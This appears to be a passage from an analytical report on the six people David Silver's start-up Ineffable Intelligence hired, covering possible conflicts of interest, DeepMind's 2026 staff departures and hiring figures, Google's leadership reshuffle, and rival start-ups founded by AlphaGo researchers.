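Partners at venture firms usually receive a share of the profits from the investments they work on, and they often keep part of that share when they leave. In a made-up example, a special purpose vehicle invests $20 million in a company and sells its stake for $100 million. If the firm keeps 20% of the $80 million profit, it gets $16 million, and a partner entitled to a tenth of the firm's share gets $1.6 million.

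It is not publicly known whether Gorham has such an arrangement. She may have given up any share of Flying Fish's profits when she left, and she may not have left completely. In June 2026, F4 Fund's directory still listed her as a "venture partner" at Flying Fish, a title firms often give to people who work with them part-time. Such directories are often out of date, so this is only weak evidence that she still had a role at the firm.

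If she does have a financial interest in both, those interests mostly align, because Flying Fish and Ineffable's staff would benefit if Ineffable became more valuable. They could still conflict in the next funding round, when Flying Fish might want to buy more shares but Ineffable would be better off selling them to an investor with more money or computing power. Flying Fish might also want to sell its stake within a few years, since venture funds have to return money to their clients, while Silver's research could take much longer.

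Buying from other companies that Flying Fish has invested in could raise the same problem. Phaidra, for example, makes software that controls the cooling in data centres. Ineffable rents its computers from Google, so it has no obvious need for this software, but it might if it built its own data centre.

These are ordinary conflicts, and there is no evidence that Gorham has handled any of them badly. Companies usually deal with them by having the person declare the interest and letting someone else make the decision. UK law requires directors to declare an interest in a company's transactions, but Gorham was not a director in early June, so she would have to do so only if her contract or company policy required it. Silver also appears to control the company, which would make it very hard for a small investor to get its way if he disagreed.

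Gorham's background also has clear advantages. She knows how investors judge a company like Ineffable, which will probably need several billion dollars more, and she had discussed its strategy and recruiting with Silver before she joined.

### Chris Apps and "mission acceleration"

Apps mainly managed research projects at DeepMind, but he seems to have done more than that on AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues list five people who managed the project, and he is the only one they also list among the 32 who designed and built the system. This suggests that he was closely involved in the research, though author lists are a rough guide to who did what, and this one doesn't specify his technical work.

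The AlphaStar paper also describes the kind of problem someone in his position would handle. To test the agents against ordinary players, DeepMind needed the cooperation of Blizzard, the game's publisher, and players had to agree to take part without knowing which opponent was the AI. Blizzard changed the set of maps a few weeks before testing, and the team used only the four old maps still available rather than retrain the agents. It had to stop one round of tests early because the agents were no longer anonymous, and it spread the final games over several accounts to make the agents harder to recognise.

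Before DeepMind, Apps helped run technology transformation programmes at Barclays and Deloitte. In a bank, such a programme might replace an old payments system while customers are still using it, which means coordinating many teams so that each finishes its work before another needs it. That experience would be useful at Ineffable, where the people building simulations, training systems and learning rules will constantly depend on one another.

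Research is harder to plan than a bank's new payments system. The bank knows roughly what the system should do, but Ineffable doesn't know which of its ideas will work, and a project that finishes on time may still discover nothing. A good research manager can make sure that a promising experiment doesn't wait three weeks for chips, and that a failing one stops before it uses too many.

Apps will lead "mission acceleration", which neither Kahn nor the company has explained. The company describes its mission as making "first contact with superintelligence", so the title presumably means helping it do that sooner, probably by setting priorities and removing delays. That would be close to his old job. The role could also cover hiring, partnerships or parts of the operations work that Gorham lists on her profile.

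It is also unclear whether Apps could slow a project down if it looked dangerous. None of the six job descriptions mentions safety, but they are only a few words long, and someone else at the company may be responsible for it.

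## What the hires show about recruiting AI researchers

Kahn described the six hires as part of a wave of departures from Google DeepMind that had made the laboratory seem to be struggling. DeepMind has lost many good people, but the six are a small and atypical part of that loss. Three of them came to Ineffable from other companies, and at least three had probably agreed to join before the worst of DeepMind's troubles in 2026.

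### Zeki's figures on who joins and who leaves

The most detailed numbers come from Zeki Data, a British company that analyses where technical people work. Nolan reported them in late August. Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information it compiled that month. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and people in similar roles, and left out managers, executives, interns and customer-facing or non-technical staff.

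In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of hires for these jobs fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. This was the steepest fall Zeki recorded for a major AI laboratory in any region.

DeepMind seems to have hired fewer people in the region while its rivals hired many more. For DeepMind's share to fall from 49% to 18.6% without a drop in its own hiring, total hires in the region would have had to grow from 100 to 263. Zeki found that hiring across the industry had grown by 23% a year since 2022, which would turn 100 hires into about 186 over three years. If the region grew at that rate, DeepMind's hires would have fallen from 49 to about 35. This is a rough estimate, because the 23% isn't specific to the region.

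Zeki also compared hires with departures worldwide. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 that had fallen to about two. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

DeepMind is still growing, because it hires two people for each one who leaves. How fast it grows depends on how many leave.

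| What happens in a year | Leave | Join | Ratio | Staff at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people leave and hiring is fast | 20 | 240 | 12 to 1 | 1,220 |
| Equally few leave, but hiring slows | 20 | 40 | 2 to 1 | 1,020 |
| Hiring stays fast, but many more leave | 120 | 240 | 2 to 1 | 1,120 |

The ratio falls from 12 to 2 in both of the lower rows, but in the middle row departures haven't risen. The published figures don't show which row is closer to DeepMind's situation, but they do suggest that its growth has slowed. Zeki put the growth of DeepMind's research and engineering staff at 27% a year since 2022. To keep growing that fast with two hires per departure, DeepMind would have to lose 27% of its staff every year and hire twice that number, which is hard to believe.

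The comparison with Anthropic is also a little unfair, because its technical staff has been growing by 152% a year, so most of them arrived recently and have had little time to leave.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The movement towards Anthropic was already visible in June 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported a finding by the venture firm SignalFire that engineers were almost 11 times as likely to go from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way. But SignalFire also found that DeepMind had kept 78% of the people it hired in the previous two years, close to Anthropic's 80% and above OpenAI's 67%.

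Zeki found that specialists in LLMs and in systems that also handle images or sound made up 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers but only 15.6% of its joiners, which Nolan calls a net loss. But if two people join for every one who leaves, 100 leavers include about 19 specialists and the 200 joiners include about 31, so DeepMind would have ended up with more specialists, though perhaps less experienced ones.

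Zeki relies on public information, so its August figures may miss some recent departures, in which case the true ratio is below 2 to 1. People often update their profiles late, as Czarnecki seems to have done, and someone who joins a secretive start-up has a reason to wait. The count also gives a departing Nobel laureate the same weight as a departing engineer in a first job.

### The reasons staff gave

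Nolan spoke to three current and two former DeepMind employees, who gave several reasons for the departures. Google has organised the laboratory more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, which leaves less room for the open-ended research that had attracted many of them. One former engineer said that people who came before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

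DeepMind also made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI that it considered strategically sensitive. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the laboratory less attractive, but the only evidence is that it became less attractive at around the same time as the rules were introduced.

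Money was another reason. Meta and Microsoft offered a lot of cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that might rise sharply when the companies went public. An employee quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". Google responded with large retention bonuses for some staff.

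The same article describes exhaustion and anger. One engineer had long been working 60-hour weeks to help Google catch up. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against an April 2026 deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June. Some London staff also believed power was moving to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and said much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London.

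### The August reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who cofounded DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive and became chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left the same day after 27 years at Google. He started Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, and it aims to automate scientific research. Alphabet's shares fell about 5%, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Two other well-known researchers had left in June. Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project, moved to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for predicting the shapes of proteins, moved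 to Anthropic.

Google said that Hassabis's and Dean's moves were unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Outsiders mostly took them as signs of trouble. The Information disagreed, arguing that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day and that Dean had become less central to Gemini.

The first half of that argument is convincing. Pichai and Hassabis made much the same point in the memos Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, where Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in Kavukcuoglu's hands "for a while". The second half is weaker, because it rests on office gossip about one person. Pichai's memo named only Dean and Ghemawat, but Vinyals had also helped lead Gemini, as The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* pointed out.

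Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power, much as it does for Ineffable. Google loses less when a researcher leaves for a company it partly owns than when one leaves for OpenAI.

### How much of this applies to the six

At most three of the six went straight from DeepMind to Ineffable: Apps, Espeholt and Oh. Oh is the clearest case, having published DiscoRL with DeepMind colleagues in October 2025 and appeared in reports of Ineffable's leadership six months later. Czarnecki had also worked at DeepMind, but came to Ineffable from Fundamental. Neither Laterre nor Gorham is known to have worked at DeepMind, so their moves can't be evidence that it is losing people.

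Three people would barely change Zeki's figures. If a hypothetical 400 researchers and engineers left DeepMind in a year, Anthropic would have taken 100 of them, Meta 84 and OpenAI 56, while Ineffable's three would be less than 1%. Zeki leaves out managers, so it might not count Apps.

The timing also makes frustration at being behind unlikely as the main reason for leaving DeepMind. Czarnecki, Espeholt and Oh were apparently on Ineffable's leadership team by late April 2026, before Google missed its June target for Gemini 3.5 Pro, before Shazeer and Jumper left, and before the August reorganisation. In late 2025 Gemini 3 had outperformed every rival model, and OpenAI had declared an internal emergency in response. Anyone who decided that winter to join Ineffable from DeepMind was leaving a laboratory that had recently been in front.

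The older complaints could still apply. DeepMind's focus on Gemini goes back to 2023 and might well have discouraged someone who wanted to spend years on new kinds of reinforcement learning. The complaint about publishing is harder to apply to Oh. DiscoRL appeared in *Nature*, with its code, about six months after the Financial Times described the stricter rules, so DeepMind did allow publication, though Oh may have had to wait for permission.

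Silver's departure is better evidence of a problem at DeepMind than the six hires. He was one of its first employees and had led its work on reinforcement learning, but he evidently thought he could do that work better elsewhere.

### Google's new models in the autumn

Google's position in AI looked weak when Fortune reported the hires. Four days earlier, Fortune (2026) had noted that Google's best model ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models.

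Eight weeks later, in late October, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index, though only selected users had access to it. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November. It scored slightly higher and cost about 17% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but ranked third because Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models by then.

This is strong evidence that DeepMind could still build leading models, but weaker evidence that the departures did no harm. Hassabis had already mentioned progress on Gemini 4 in his August memo, so Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals may have worked on it before they left. Any harm from their leaving is more likely to appear in models that DeepMind starts without them.

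The recovery weakens the prediction that a laboratory which falls behind will lose its best people, fall further behind, and then lose more. That is less likely at Google, which has its own chips, a lot of money and thousands of other researchers, so it can replace a few famous people more easily than a start-up could.

### Other companies led by AlphaGo researchers

Ineffable is one of several companies that people from AlphaGo or AlphaStar have started or helped to start.

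Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked with Silver on AlphaGo, left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI with Misha Laskin, who had led work on Gemini's reward models. Reflection began with coding agents and now builds models that anyone can download, the first large one released in October 2026. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI companies, estimates that Reflection spends roughly $150 million a month on rented computing. At that rate, Ineffable would spend its seed round in a little over seven months.

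Thore Graepel, another member of the AlphaGo team, left DeepMind in the summer of 2026 and launched Metis Reasoning in London that October. The company has about 12 staff (Constantin, 2026, *Metis Reasoning*). It aims to separate an AI system's knowledge from its reasoning. The system would keep an explicit record of its claims and its confidence in each, and would add a new claim only when the evidence supported it. Graepel called this "a generalisation of AlphaGo" in an interview (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*). The company says it has a working prototype, but it has not published any independent tests.

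| Company | Researcher from AlphaGo or AlphaStar | Left DeepMind | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Ioannis Antonoglou | 2024 | Downloadable models, after an early focus on coding agents |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | January 2026 | Reinforcement learning without human data |
| Metis Reasoning | Thore Graepel | Summer 2026 | Explicit records of knowledge, with a separate reasoning process |
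| Discovery Loop | Oriol Vinyals | August 2026 | AI that runs research experiments, starting with machine learning |

These researchers drew different lessons from similar work. Metis, like Ineffable's investor Lightspeed, uses Move 37 to argue for its approach. It points out that AlphaGo's network had put the chance of a human expert playing the move at about one in 10,000, and credits the move to AlphaGo's subsequent search through possible moves. AlphaGo used both learning and search, so Move 37 doesn't show which matters more.

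Working on AlphaGo or AlphaStar doesn't commit anyone to Silver's method. Vinyals led AlphaStar with Silver but joined Dean, who had brought him to Google 13 years earlier. Graepel's cofounders, by contrast, come from biotechnology, robotics and consulting.

### Money

Researchers might join a company like Ineffable for money, for freedom to do their own research, to work with people they know, or because they believe in its method. One person can have all four reasons, and none of the six seems to have publicly explained the move.

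Nothing is known about what Ineffable pays them, but Reflection's history shows how people can get rich at a company without a product. An early employee who owned 0.5% of Reflection in March 2025, when investors valued it at about $545 million, would have held a stake worth about $2.7 million. That October the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, so new investors got a quarter of it and the employee's share would have shrunk to 0.375%. Turing Post (2026) puts the company's value at $25 billion before the investment it raised in 2026. At that valuation the stake would be worth about $94 million on paper, although Reflection had not yet released its flagship model.

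Ineffable's valuation would have to reach about $234 billion to grow from its April level by the same multiple as Reflection's had. People who received shares before April could do well with a much smaller rise. Money may therefore have mattered to any of the six, but someone who mainly wanted to get rich with little risk would have been better off choosing Anthropic or OpenAI, which already had large revenues.

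### Research freedom

Because DeepMind is focused on Gemini, freedom is a plausible reason for Oh to have joined Ineffable, and perhaps for Espeholt and Apps too. Freedom doesn't explain Czarnecki's latest move, since he was already chief technology officer of a start-up, but it might explain why he had left DeepMind.

Ineffable also gives its staff a limited kind of freedom. They don't have to improve a chatbot, but the company has promised investors that it will pursue reinforcement learning without human data. A researcher who decided after a year that pretraining was useful would probably have more freedom to pursue it at DeepMind. Graepel has a similar complaint about the leading laboratories, where he thinks the emphasis on larger models means that "a lot of other research is falling by the wayside". A founder can choose to pursue that neglected research, but people who join later mostly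 have to accept the founder's choice.

### Known colleagues

The evidence is strongest for this reason. When the company launched in April, The Deep Dive wrote, "So far, all it has is David Silver." Five of the six already knew him, four from DeepMind and Gorham from her efforts to invest.

Other DeepMind researchers have followed former colleagues to start-ups. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that an unusually large number of researchers were starting companies and "bringing some of their friends with them".

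Past work together is better evidence of how Silver chose people than of why they accepted. He may have asked many others who said no, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the other 38 AlphaStar authors he approached.

### Belief in the method

Oh has spent years looking for better learning rules, Czarnecki studied agents that learn from one another, and Laterre worked on training agents without human examples. Ineffable would let all three keep working on ideas they had already chosen. For Laterre, who has no known history with Silver, this is the best-supported reason for joining. Gorham also seems to have first approached Silver because she was interested in reinforcement learning, though as an investor she would also have wanted a profit.

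A career in reinforcement learning doesn't show that a researcher thinks pretraining is a mistake. Most companies that train LLMs now hire people with reinforcement learning skills. AlphaStar began by imitating human players, and Espeholt's training systems work equally well for an agent that starts from an LLM. Apps manages research, and nothing in his record suggests he prefers one method.

It is hard to tell belief in the method from loyalty to Silver while he runs the company and insists on the method. The difference would show if Ineffable ever began to pretrain its agents on human text, because only those who came for the method would then have a reason to leave.
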